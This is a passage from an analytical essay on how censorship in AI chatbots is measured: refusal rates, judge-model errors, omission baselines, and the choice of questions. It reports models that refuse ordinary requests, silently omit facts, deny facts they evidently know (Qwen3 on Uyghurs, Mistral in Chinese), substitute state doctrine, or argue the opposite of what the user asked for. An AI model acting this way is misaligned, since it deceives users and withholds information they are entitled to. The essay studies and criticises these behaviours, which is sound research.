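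Some responses are hard to classify. SpeechMap has found models that refuse to help and then deliver what the user asked for. A keyword list would count such a response as a refusal. Li and colleagues would count it as a full answer, because they grade a response by what it does rather than what it says it will do. Their rule also catches models that accept a request and then carry out a harmless version of it. In their study, 39% of the non-compliant responses included substantive help with something other than the request, and these still count as refusals under the rule.

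The reply "I don't know who that is" is also hard to classify. Noels and colleagues gave their judge each political figure's Wikipedia page and asked whether the model's description broadly matched it, did not match it, or was a refusal. The judge sometimes labeled claims of ignorance as refusals. Such a reply may be honest, but language models often invent a biography for someone they have little information about, so Noels and colleagues suspect that unusual caution about certain people could itself be a form of censorship. A tester could look for other evidence, for instance by asking about an event in which the person took part. If the model then names the person, its claim of ignorance was false.

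The same judge also made plain mistakes. When Gemini pointed out that there were two famous men called Michael Collins, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut, the judge labeled this a refusal.

Judge models can refuse as well. Li and colleagues could not grade 0.5% of the responses in their study because the judge declined to classify them. The missing grades probably aren't random, since offensive material is more likely to make the judge refuse, and models that comply with offensive requests produce more of it.

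### SpeechMap's change of judge

In 2026 SpeechMap replaced its judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, with xAI's Grok-4.1-fast and regraded about 569,000 responses from 269 models with the new judge. The regrade is an unusually large test of how much a score depends on the judge.

SpeechMap changed judges mainly to save money. Judging one model's responses cost $9.91 on average with the old judge and $0.66 with the new one. SpeechMap also wanted a judge that would never block offensive material and would leave the overall scores roughly unchanged. Keeping the scores stable makes the rankings comparable over time, but it favors a judge that reproduces GPT-4o's averages, whether or not those were correct.

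SpeechMap tested the candidate judges on responses that GPT-4o had already graded. It took 100 from each grade, then added another 100 complete answers to the questions that models were least willing to answer, to see whether any candidate would block them. Most candidates agreed with GPT-4o on just under 80% of the responses. The project then reviewed 60 responses on which the candidates broadly disagreed with GPT-4o, and corrected some of the labels. This review could catch mistakes that only GPT-4o made, but not those that all the judges shared.

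On the full data the two judges agreed much more often, because clear answers and clear refusals make up most of it. About 31,000 labels changed, or roughly 5%:

| GPT-4o's label | Grok-4.1-fast's label | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Evasive | 11,095 |
| Evasive | Complete | 9,637 |
| Evasive | Denial | 4,796 |
| Denial | Evasive | 4,229 |
| Denial | Complete | 742 |
| Complete | Denial | 107 |

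Nearly all the changes moved responses into or out of "evasive". The judges seldom disagreed about whether a response was a full answer or a flat refusal. The complete grade lost 11,202 responses and gained 10,379, a net loss of 823, so the average share of complete answers fell only slightly, from 63.76% to 63.62%.

Individual models' scores changed much more. Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini rose 10.6 points, from 53.7% to 64.3%, and Google's Gemma 3 27B fell 8.0 points. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 27.1% to 20.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 34.9% to 29.0%. In the lab ranking, which averages each company's recent models, Anthropic's score dropped from 42.9 to 39.3, moving it from 19th place to 20th, behind Alibaba. The new judge graded the same text as the old one, so none of these differences came from changes in the models.

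SpeechMap regards the shifts as minor for following trends over time. That is fair for the field as a whole but less convincing for comparisons between companies, because a difference of three or four points between two companies could come entirely from the choice of judge.

### Why errors that cancel can still mislead

Let R be a model's true refusal rate. Suppose the judge misses a share *a* of its refusals and wrongly flags a share *b* of its other responses. Then:

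measured rate = R(1 − a) + (1 − R)b

Suppose two companies' models both refuse 40% of requests. The first company's model declines indirectly, by changing the subject, so the judge misses 15% of its refusals. The judge also misclassifies 2% of its answers as refusals, which gives a measured rate of 35.2%. The second company's model surrounds good answers with warnings. The judge misses 2% of its refusals but misclassifies 10% of its answers as refusals, which gives a measured rate of 45.2%. The average of the two measured rates is 40.2%, close to the true rate, but the ten-point gap between them comes entirely from the judge's errors.

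Adding more prompts wouldn't reduce the bias, because the judge would repeat the same errors. The bias comes from differences in style, which varies by developer. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while 92% of GPT-4o's gave no reason. The Oversight Board observed that Claude models tended to answer requests for a political opinion with related facts or several perspectives. A judge has to decide whether such answers are evasive, which might explain why Anthropic's scores fell when the judge changed. SpeechMap's figures can't settle this, because they show only that the judges disagree, not which one was right.

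A study could correct for this by having people label a sample of each model's responses, estimating *a* and *b* separately for each model and solving for R:

R = (measured rate − b) / (1 − a − b)

Labelling 100 responses from each of 269 models by hand would take 26,900 labels, which is a lot for volunteers. An option that takes less work is to publish every score under two or three judges and treat models as tied when the judges rank them differently.

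The judge's maker matters too, because a judge might favor its maker's models. Grok-4.1-fast comes from xAI, which led SpeechMap's lab ranking until Mistral overtook it in the same update. SpeechMap had a similar conflict before, since it also ranks OpenAI, which made the previous judge. The results don't show favoritism, as xAI's score moved by no more than a point, but most of its models already scored so high that even a biased judge could hardly have raised them. Weidener and colleagues avoided the problem by using three judges from companies with no model in the test. When they later added a model from NVIDIA, which had supplied one of the judges, they replaced the panel for that model. When all three judges disagreed, they recorded the most restrictive label, which raises refusal rates slightly.

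### What a score belongs to

Even a perfect judge grades only the text that a particular service returned on a particular day. When xAI released grok-4-fast, the model scored well below the company's usual SpeechMap scores of over 90%. Someone at xAI then asked for a retest. According to SpeechMap, the company had changed the model's system prompt to reduce refusals. The score rose from 77.5% to 94.1% in reasoning mode, where the model works through a problem before answering, and from 77.9% to 97.9% without it.

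SpeechMap reports no change to the model's weights. If the weights didn't change, the two scores describe the same weights under different instructions, and neither is a score for "grok-4-fast" independent of its instructions. Whether or not the weights changed, users got a more permissive service, which SpeechMap reasonably counts as a success. The retest also gave xAI an advantage over any company that hadn't noticed its score or hadn't asked for a retest.

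Settings can matter as much as instructions. A later model, Grok 4.20, scored 98.2% in reasoning mode and 62.6% without it. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative system prompts on five models, using 36 of their questions. Depending on the wording, the refusal rates of Anthropic's two models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the other three models varied by between 26.7 and 86.7. The order of the providers didn't change, so a ranking can stay the same even when the choice of prompt makes individual scores unreliable. But a tester who uses one system prompt for every model still affects how permissive some of them look. The Oversight Board told every model to follow the user's instructions exactly, which presumably lowered some refusal rates more than others.

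A model's name doesn't guarantee which model will answer, either. xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026* lists both grok-4-fast, the retested model, and Grok-4.1-fast, SpeechMap's new judge, among the models being retired. SpeechMap had chosen that judge only in March, and Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, quotes the project's author complaining about less than two weeks' notice. The original announcement said that requests to the old models would stop working, but according to xAI's current guide, they go to grok-4.3 instead.

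The redirect is more convenient than an error for most customers but worse for a researcher, because a script that requests the old judge will keep running and return plausible labels from a different model. SpeechMap has kept its responses and both sets of labels public, so others can still regrade the text, though no longer with the judge that produced the current scores.

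## Detecting silent omissions and false answers

Omissions are harder to detect than refusals because they aren't visible in the response. Suppose a model describes a general's career in four paragraphs and never mentions that the general's troops shot demonstrators. The answer also leaves out the general's school and hobbies, but nobody would call that censorship. Because every answer leaves out almost everything that could be said about its subject, a tester can count omissions only after deciding what the answer should have contained.

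That decision is the baseline. Let B be the set of points that a full answer would contain, and A the set of points that the model mentioned. Then:

omission rate = (number of points in B but not in A) / (number of points in B)

A comes from the text of the answer, apart from any mistakes the judge makes, while B comes from the tester. If an answer doesn't mention the shooting, it has an omission when the tester included the shooting in B, but otherwise it may be complete. Refusal rates also depend on the tester, but people mostly agree on whether a response is a refusal, and they agree much less about what belongs in a short biography.

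Detecting false answers also requires a baseline of known correct answers. This baseline is a little easier to build than one for omissions, because it has to be correct but not complete.

### Where a baseline can come from

One option is to compare answers with an encyclopedia. *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew its questions from a downloaded copy of Wikipedia and had a judge model look for several faults in the answers, including missing key information. An encyclopedia is independent of the models, and anyone can check what it contained on a given date. But a long article holds hundreds of facts and a chatbot's answer perhaps twenty, so the tester still has to decide which facts are key. Wikipedia's language editions also differ in what they cover.

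Experts can make that choice in advance. Pan and Xu's rule that an answer about Gao Yu must mention her arrest is a very short expert list. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, used a list of ten false claims from Chinese state-affiliated media. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* reports that five Chinese models repeated or failed to correct these claims 60% of the time. Anyone can read such a list and dispute its items, but it can't detect anything the experts didn't think of. Ten claims that all favor Beijing also can't show whether a model protects some other government. The 60% figure combines cases where models repeated a falsehood with cases where they dodged the question.

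Other models' answers can serve as a third baseline. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on topics sensitive in China to DeepSeek-R1 and a group of mostly Western models, then measured how far each model's answers deviated from the rest. R1 deviated more than the others in all ten categories of question, but it didn't stand out on 100 questions about sensitive US politics. According to the study, a baseline of Eastern models could have given different results. The scores show that R1 differs from mostly Western models, but deciding whether R1 is the one leaving things out takes further judgment.

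The fourth baseline is the same model in another language or setting. In that study, the copy of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not diverge on the Chinese topics. Researchers who ran R1 from downloaded weights had found censorship, so a change of host doesn't reliably remove it. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) varied the setting directly by adding a system prompt that specified the country where a company was using the model. Chinese models generally took fewer pro-China positions when that country was the United States.

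Comparing a model with itself avoids many problems, since the two answers come from the same developer and often the same weights. But it can't detect a restriction that affects both answers equally. In a benchmark on Taiwan, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives DeepSeek Chat and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, one point out of ten each in both Chinese and English, so neither model shows a gap between languages. Several Western models did worse in Chinese than in English, so a tester who looked only at the gap would conclude that the Western models were the restricted ones.

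Findings differ on how much the language of a prompt affects Chinese models' answers. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, ran over 100 prompts on about 30 topics for *Controlling information in the age of AI* and got almost identical results in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found the most propaganda in R1's answers to questions in Simplified Chinese, less in Traditional Chinese and almost none in English. The two tests used different questions and definitions, which may be enough to explain the disagreement.

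### How Noels and colleagues counted omissions

Noels and colleagues used agreement among models as their baseline. They started with 3,991 well-known people who had Wikipedia articles in all six official languages of the United Nations, and kept the 2,371 who were politicians, diplomats, soldiers, activists or political scientists. They gave fourteen models the request "Tell me about [Person X]" in whichever of the six languages each model supported, and collected 156,486 responses. About 3.3% were refusals, and the researchers excluded another 8.8% because they did not match the person in question.

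The researchers then made the remaining descriptions comparable, because two models can report the same fact in different words. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash compare each description with three lists: the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and crimes under international conventions, from genocide to corruption. For every item, Gemini recorded whether the description said the person had advanced the goal, the right or the fight against the crime, harmed it, done both or done neither. The researchers instructed Gemini to use only the description and add no opinion of its own.

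Each description thus became a set of praises and accusations. If at least 80% of the models that validly described a person made the same accusation, the researchers counted an omission against every model that didn't make it. They treated praise the same way. The lists also limit what can count as an omission. A model could leave out a politician's humiliating election defeat without affecting its score, because losing an election neither breaks nor advances a norm.

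The refusals partly matched the models' home countries. The two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often when asked about people born in Russia, and they refused very often in Russian. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more often about people born in China than about others. Gemini with its default safety filters refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. The pattern across languages was less consistent. DeepSeek, Qwen and France's Mistral refused most often in Arabic, and Claude and GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese than in other languages.

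Ranking the models by omissions gave a different order. Claude, YandexGPT and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan tended to omit the most. For people born in China, Wenxiaoyan rarely refused but often omitted information, so a test of refusals alone would have missed most of what it withheld. Every model omitted some information. For example, at least 80% of the models accused each of 310 people from developed countries outside the United States of a crime, but GPT-4o left out any such accusation for 9% of them.

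Noels and colleagues call these results "not clear cut", and answer length is one reason. The three models with the highest omission rates also wrote the shortest answers. Claude averaged 1,011 tokens (word fragments), Wenxiaoyan 1,052 and YandexGPT 1,155. The next shortest was GPT-4o at 1,687, and DeepSeek averaged 2,884. A model that writes a third as much will mention fewer crimes even if it has no restrictions. The researchers published the lengths but didn't adjust for them. They suggest that short answers might also help a model's score by leading the judge to read more into minor details, but I would be surprised if this outweighed having less room to mention crimes. Asking every model for 300 words would have settled much of the question of whether length explains the omissions.

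The numbers for China are also small. In the English-language results on crimes, the models reached the 80% level for only nine of the 57 people born in China, compared with 102 of 408 from the rest of Asia. With nine people, one more omission raises a model's rate by 11 percentage points.

Refusals also distort the omission rate, because a model can't omit facts about a person it won't discuss. DeepSeek declined to describe Liu Xiaobo, so that response counts only as a refusal. If a model refuses to discuss the people it is most restricted about, its omission rate reflects only its answers about other people and may be misleadingly low.

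### Changing the panel changes who omits

Seven of the 14 models came from American companies, three from China, two from Russia, and one each from France and Israel. Noels and colleagues acknowledge that this mix of models may overstate omissions by non-Western models.

A prime minister ordered a violent crackdown and also ran a program that halved rural poverty. Suppose that every Western model mentions the crackdown and not the program, while every Chinese model does the reverse. Three testers apply the 80% rule with different panels of ten:

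| Panel | Models that mention the crackdown | Models that mention the poverty program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Western, 2 Chinese | 80% | 20% | The Chinese models omit the crackdown |
| 5 Western, 5 Chinese | 50% | 50% | Nobody omits anything |
| 2 Western, 8 Chinese | 20% | 80% | The Western models omit the poverty program |

The answers are the same in all three rows. A balanced panel doesn't solve the problem either, because it finds no omissions, even though every answer in the example leaves out something important.

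The 80% rule can also hide omissions by Chinese models. A point counts only if at least 12 of the 14 models mention it, so if three leave it out, it drops out of the baseline. The method can therefore detect omissions by at most two models on any one point, even when refusals shrink the panel. If all three Chinese models on the panel left out the same official's part in a massacre, the method would record no omission.

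This may be one reason the models so rarely reached 80% on people born in China, although they may also know less about some of these people. A lower threshold would help with shared omissions. At 60%, nine of 14 models would be enough, so the rule could detect an omission shared by as many as five. But it would also bring in points, such as a minor corruption charge from decades ago, that many models leave out for ordinary reasons.

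### Withholding and ignorance

Even with a perfect baseline, a model might omit a fact because it never learned it. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence that Chinese models have learned facts that they leave out or deny. They mainly studied two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, whose weights anyone can download.

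The researchers had a language model write 960 questions on 12 topics, such as Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs, and selected the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used 10 of these to tune their methods and the other 90 for the test. To collect reference facts, they had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini answer each question 20 times. They kept only facts that appeared in at least three of the answers and passed a check by a Google model, which left more than 1,500. For a question about symbols that people use to remember June 4, 1989, the facts included candles and the image of Tank Man, the protester who stood in front of a column of tanks.

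Qwen3-32B contradicted at least one reference fact in about 37% of its responses and refused in about 6%. The researchers chose questions that drew falsehoods, and favored questions the model sometimes answered truthfully over those it always refused, so neither figure describes how the model handles Chinese politics in general. The low refusal rate is partly a result of this selection and should not be compared with Pan and Xu's 10 to 60%.

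The evidence of hidden knowledge is much stronger. When asked the same question about Uyghurs repeatedly, Qwen3-32B usually gave a false answer but occasionally a correct one, which a model without the facts could hardly do. The researchers also trained the smaller Qwen3 model further on examples of honest behavior unrelated to the sensitive topics. Ten answers to each question together contained 26% of the reference facts before this training and 73% after it. The training examples didn't include these facts, so the model must have had them already. When shown their own answers as if another model had written them, the models also identified the false ones almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini did.

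A test like this can prove that a model knows a fact, but it can't prove that the model doesn't, because the extra training may have failed to bring the fact out. The baseline is also only what two American companies' models agree on. This matters more for omissions, where the result depends on what GPT-4.1-mini counts as worth mentioning, than for contradictions, which are wrong whoever compiled the list.

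Outsiders can't retrain a model whose weights are secret, but they can still question it in another language. Mendès France (2026), in *Europe, we have a problem*, collected more than 4,400 answers from models that European companies offer. Mistral Medium, which Mistral built itself, denied the existence of the camps in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 answers in Chinese, and in none of ten in French and English. The model evidently has the information, but it could have picked up the denial from Chinese text in its training data, so the result doesn't show that anyone at Mistral decided to withhold it. The result also casts doubt on the LessWrong post's use of a Mistral model as its unbiased control, because a control that is sound in English may be badly wrong in Chinese.

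Casademunt and colleagues found that Qwen3 states falsehoods on subjects where it has the facts. This also weakens Noels and colleagues' reason for discarding false answers, which was that a company is unlikely to steer its model into making things up. The effect on the earlier study is limited because its filter only checked whether a description was vaguely about the right person. It would remove an answer that called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist, but keep one that identified him correctly and gave a false reason for his imprisonment.

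### Doctrine and counterarguments in place of answers

A model can also replace the information it omits with something else, such as a government's official position. In September 2026 the German AI company Aleph Alpha published a benchmark of 967 hand-picked questions on subjects that are sensitive in China. A judge model sorted the answers by whether they gave a balanced account, repeated the official position, evaded the question or refused. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), an article on a Czech site about AI, six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers 17% to 41% of the time, compared with 70% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92% for Mistral Small.

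DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions. Every Chinese model gave balanced answers at least 17% of the time, so doctrine and evasion made up at most about 16% of DeepSeek's responses. A Chinese model that never refused would have had at least 59% in those two categories. DeepSeek would therefore rank last by refusals but could rank first among the six by how rarely it repeats the party line.

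Jarvis AI points out that Aleph Alpha, which sells what it calls sovereign AI to governments and companies, benefits if Chinese competitors look bad. It adds that the company published its method and sample answers, so others can check them. The label "balanced" needs the most checking, because a judge that applies it is comparing the answer with some idea of what a fair account includes, which is the baseline problem again in a less visible form.

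Ozerov's tests for Vals AI, an American company that evaluates models, agree with Aleph Alpha's on the main point. DeepSeek's latest model had a high refusal rate on political topics, while other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions instead. But when asked in English whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu, began its answer with "Yes" and cited United Nations documentation. Reporters Without Borders saw a similar split. DeepSeek refused most often but did so plainly, while Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen gave longer answers that were sometimes misleading.

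Doctrine can appear in answers about other countries too. When Aleph Alpha asked Qwen 3.6 about censorship in the United States, the answer started with a fairly balanced description and ended with a defense of China's internet controls. Counting omissions would not detect this, because the problem is what the answer adds. A tester with a list of facts about American censorship might have found nothing missing. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF) on models from ten companies, describes this kind of answer as guidance of public opinion, which it distinguishes from blocking topics. It found such guidance on religion and culture as well as on the well-known sensitive subjects.

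American and European models sometimes substitute answers in a different way, by arguing the opposite side. A user asks for the case against a policy and gets the case for it. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, reported in 2025 that some models did this in 22% of cases. A search for refusal phrases would miss these responses, because the model never declines and may write several good paragraphs. But a careful judge can catch them by comparing the answer with the request, without an encyclopedia or panel. The user can see the switch too, whereas a user who is given doctrine may see nothing wrong unless they already know the subject.

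### Whether a hidden omission is worse than a refusal

Critics usually object to hidden omissions because, unlike refusals, they give no warning. Doctrine in a chatbot's answers has a further effect, which Waight and colleagues, quoted in Fortune (2026), call "laundering government-manipulated content into ostensibly objective text". Readers who find a claim in a state newspaper can take the source into account, but they can't do that when a chatbot repeats the claim without its source.

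Hidden distortions can also spread to other people and other models. Ozerov found that some models doing routine work inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China, which a user might pass on without noticing. Aleph Alpha found the party line in 17% of answers from Nemotron Cascade 2, a model by the American company Nvidia. It attributes this to training examples written by DeepSeek and Qwen models, though these made up only about 3,500 of the 9.3 million examples. If this interpretation is right, distorted answers can pass from one company's models to another's without anyone intending it.

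However, an incomplete answer usually gives the user more information than a refusal. An account of June 1989 that mentions the protests but not the deaths still gives the user a date and place to search for. Omissions are also much harder to measure. A refusal is usually obvious from the text, while an apparent omission may come from a short answer, a gap in the model's knowledge or an odd panel. Penalizing omissions heavily would therefore penalize many of these answers by mistake. It might also push developers toward padded answers that mention every accusation.

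Some arithmetic helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose a full answer contains n equally important points. A refusal costs the user all n. An omission costs the user m points, and because there is no warning, each counts d times as much as a point lost to an open refusal. The omission is worse when:

d × m > n

If an answer silently omits two points out of ten, it is worse than an open refusal only if the lack of warning makes each lost point more than five times as bad. If it omits eight, the lack of warning needs to make each lost point only slightly more than 1.25 times as bad. So people who disagree about whether omission is worse than refusal may have different cases in mind. False answers don't fit this calculation well, because they can leave the user worse off than no answer. For example, a person who believes that nobody died in Beijing in June 1989 is worse off than one who knows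 nothing about it.

Reasonable people can choose different values of d, but measuring only refusals sets it to zero. If a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and its developer retrains it to answer those 60 with the official position, its refusal rate falls from 60% to 0%. This would look like the largest possible improvement on a ranking by refusals, but users get no more of the facts than before and have less reason to suspect that any are missing.

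Some Chinese models seem to be changing in this direction. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes such a shift in models that interpret images, including four generations of Alibaba's models from August 2024 to November 2025. The shift may have causes other than foreign rankings. China's own test, as CEIAS describes it, accepts either a refusal or an answer within approved bounds, and customers presumably prefer a chatbot that answers.

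Vals AI lets readers of its results choose how to score refusals. Its scale runs from −1 for the least pro-China answers to +1 for the most, and readers can count a refusal as 0, count it as +1 or leave it out. Suppose model A refuses 60 questions out of 100 and averages −0.5 on the other 40, while model B answers everything and averages +0.1. If refusals count as 0, A scores −0.2 and looks less pro-China than B. If they are left out, A scores −0.5 and the difference grows. If they count as +1, A scores +0.4 and looks more pro-China than B.

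## Choosing which questions to ask

A refusal rate always describes a list of questions that somebody chose. A pollster who wants to know how Americans will vote can sample the population of American voters, but people can ask a chatbot an unlimited number of things, and no register of them exists to sample from.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of testing language models, treats the questions as a sample from an unseen "super-population". Error bars then show how much a score might change if the tester drew new questions from that population, but not whether it was the right population to choose. Few benchmarks choose their questions purely at random. Of the 445 reviewed in *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), most of which test what models can do, 7% relied only on random sampling and another 12.3% used only datasets that were already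 at hand.

### How the mix of questions can reverse a ranking

Take two invented models. Model A refuses 80% of questions on Chinese politics and 5% of questions on medicine. Model B refuses 5% of the political questions and 40% of the medical ones. If politics makes up a share p of the list and medicine the rest, their refusal rates are:

A = 0.80p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.75p

B = 0.05p + 0.40(1 − p) = 0.40 − 0.35p

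The two are equal when 1.10p = 0.35, so p is about 0.32. B looks more restricted below that share, and A looks more restricted above it.

| Share of politics in the list | Model A refuses | Model B refuses | More restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5% | 36.5% | B |
| 25% | 23.8% | 31.3% | B |
| 32% | 29% | 29% | Tie |
| 50% | 42.5% | 22.5% | A |
| 90% | 72.5% | 8.5% | A |

Asking more questions doesn't make a score less dependent on the mix of topics. With 1,000 questions, half of them political, the usual margin of error on A's score is about 3 percentage points, but cutting politics to a quarter of the list lowers that score by almost 19 points.

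Changing the mix of questions can reverse the ranking only because each model refuses more than the other on one of the subjects. Rankings on tests of ability also depend on the mix. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) shows that choosing different tasks from a language benchmark drastically reorders the best models, although models that are poor at everything stay near the bottom. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), 29.5% of pairs among 15 models swap places between science questions and questions on art and sports. Refusal rankings may well be more sensitive to the mix than ability rankings, because a content policy singles out particular subjects.

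### Starting from known censorship

Many testers start with subjects that one government censors, as Pan and Xu did for their 145 questions. Casademunt and colleagues told the language model that wrote their questions to pick famous aspects of each topic that Chinese models were likely to distort or refuse to discuss. Such questions are an efficient way to find out whether Chinese models censor, but a poor basis for ranking models from different countries, because many of them cover one government's restrictions and hardly any cover those of other governments. In the invented example, p would be close to 100%.

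In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to cover more countries. Half of their 3,600 prompts come from a collection of censored tweets covering Germany, France, India, Turkey and Russia. The other half started as prompts that are sensitive in China, which a language model rewrote to fit other settings, such as France, Italy or Israel.

The moved prompts add countries without adding many kinds of restriction. A question about Tibetan independence might become one about Corsica, which French companies have no obvious reason to avoid. The tweets are better in this respect because a government or the platform actually restricted each one, but the collection mixes government-requested removals with removals under the platform's own rules. A version of DeepSeek-R1 turned both sets into prompts, which is an odd choice because it may have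 softened the subjects on which it is itself restricted.

### Encyclopedia pages and one country's controversies

A tester can instead start with a broad list of topics and see what models refuse. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) did this with their AI Watchman system, described in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. Its 421 topics include 401 from the research topics of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, and 20 that earlier research had found heavily censored on the Chinese web. The researchers matched the topics to 3,121 English Wikipedia pages, translated the pages into Chinese, and asked models to repeat each one.

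Between July and September 2025, GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the pages and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%. DeepSeek's chat model refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. On the 20 Chinese topics, DeepSeek refused about 31%, GPT-4.1 4.9% and GPT-5 0.4%. So GPT-4.1 looks more restricted than DeepSeek on the full list but far less restricted on the Chinese topics. If the pages are spread evenly over the topics, the Chinese topics make up about 5% of the list, and raising their share to about 10% would push DeepSeek's overall refusal rate above GPT-4.1's.

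This reversal is less certain than the invented one. GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as a reason in 69.8% of its refusals. Without those refusals, its overall rate would be about 1.2%, and DeepSeek would refuse more on both lists. Dai and colleagues doubt that length was the real reason. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, saying it was too long, but repeated longer pages in more than 380 cases.

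Using encyclopedia text also introduces bias. The researchers chose Wikipedia for its neutral tone, so that a refusal would more likely be about the subject than the wording. But that neutrality also makes refusals rare, and a model that repeats an encyclopedia's account of abortion may still refuse to argue for or against it. The topics also reflect what an American pollster studies, from gun policy to the politics of Covid-19. Some pages are only loosely connected to a social issue. The criminal justice pages, for instance, include police dramas, many of which OpenAI's moderation filter flagged as violent.

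A fixed list of questions does make it possible to see changes over time. GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel-related pages rose from 20% to 60% in the second half of August 2025. In early September, GPT-5's rate on abortion rose from 0% to 20%, but only two newly refused pages caused the increase. Sending the same request many times matters with numbers this small. GPT-4.1 had not previously refused to repeat a page on anti-abortion movements, but when the researchers asked it 100 times, it refused 75 times.

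### News coverage and the problem of balance

If a list drawn from one country is biased, an obvious remedy is to draw from two. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) collected 13,374 news articles, used software to group them by subject, and picked 60 issues by hand. Thirty are about China and come from American news outlets, and the other thirty are about the United States and come from Chinese outlets. They put each issue into 100 writing requests, with three framings and two languages, for a total of 36,000 prompts per model.

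They mainly wanted to compare the positions that models take, but they also recorded refusals:

| Model | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.7% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.4% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3 | 0.5% | 2.8% | 1.7% | 5.3% |

Averaging the four columns gives 1.1% for GPT-4o-mini, just under 1.2% for Llama, just over 1.2% for DeepSeek and 2.6% for Qwen. This balanced average makes DeepSeek look almost the same as the American models. It hides the most informative result in the table, which is that DeepSeek refused about four times as often as GPT-4o-mini on Chinese issues in Chinese, but least or almost least on the other three sets.

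The two halves also overlap, because subjects that are sensitive in China appear in both. Searching Chinese news for articles about the United States finds what interests the Chinese press, so the American half includes US policy on Taiwan, US policy toward Hong Kong, and China's report on human rights in America. Domestic disputes that the other country's press ignores are likely to appear in neither half, although gun violence did make the list. The design also balances only two countries, which is reasonable for Lim and Röttger's question, but an Indian or Russian regulator would learn little from it.

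Balancing by topic has a different problem, because someone has to decide what counts as one topic. Suppose a tester gives Chinese politics and medicine equal space. Politics is then 50% of the list, and model A looks more restricted. A second tester thinks medicine is too broad, splits it into drug doses, diagnosis and mental health, and gives all four topics equal space. Politics is now 25% of the list, and model B looks more restricted, although both lists are balanced. Balancing prevents crude stacking of the questions, but the tester's choice of categories can still affect the result, much as choosing weights after the test would.

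Using real user requests might replace the tester's judgment with what people actually ask. Lim and Röttger do this only in part. They take the form of each request, such as a letter to one's boss, the plot of a novel or the outline of a report, from IssueBench, a dataset of realistic user prompts, but they take the issue each request is about from the news.

A sample of users' complete requests would be useful for estimating how often a typical user meets a refusal. But it would probably contain a great deal of email and homework and very little about Tiananmen, so a model could refuse every question about the massacre with almost no effect on its score. People may also stop asking questions that a chatbot always refuses, in which case the most effective restrictions would appear least often in its logs. And because companies have different customers, scoring each model on its own users'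 requests would reflect differences between the users as well as the models.

### Restrictions outside the expected topics

All these methods rely on the assumption that someone knows roughly which topics to ask about. CEIAS tested that assumption by asking four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and entities, on topics ranging from national cuisine to the treatment of political opposition. It scored how far each answer shifted from that country or entity toward China, so it measured substitution rather than refusal. For example, when asked how Australia views the international order, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 began with Australia but soon moved on to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party.

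Material about China took up much or all of 551 answers in English, or almost 10%, excluding those about Taiwan, which CEIAS analyzed separately. The topic mattered more than the country. Questions about food and geography got ordinary answers unless they concerned Taiwan, while questions about human rights or press freedom could prompt official Chinese phrases whether the country was Estonia or the United States. On political opposition, Kimi failed 69% of the time and DeepSeek 19%.

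A tester who assumes that Chinese restrictions cover only Chinese subjects would probably class questions about Estonian human rights as harmless. The tester would then miss the substituted answers, or conclude that the model is generally evasive when the trigger was political. The study is limited because it ran each question once per language and Claude did the scoring without a blinded human panel to check it. Still, the repeated stock phrases, such as "win-win cooperation" in answers about third countries, are hard to explain as scoring errors.

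Researchers can also find unexpected restrictions by accident. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) describes a test of whether models give the same facts to different kinds of people. Only 95 of its 37,500 queries returned errors, and the researchers first blamed their own software. But about 70% of the errors concerned the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and they came from only two models, both by Mistral. These errors may reflect a deliberate restriction or a technical fault. The overall error rate of 0.25% doesn't show this pattern, and researchers using only a list of Chinese topics would have missed it.

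### Language and task

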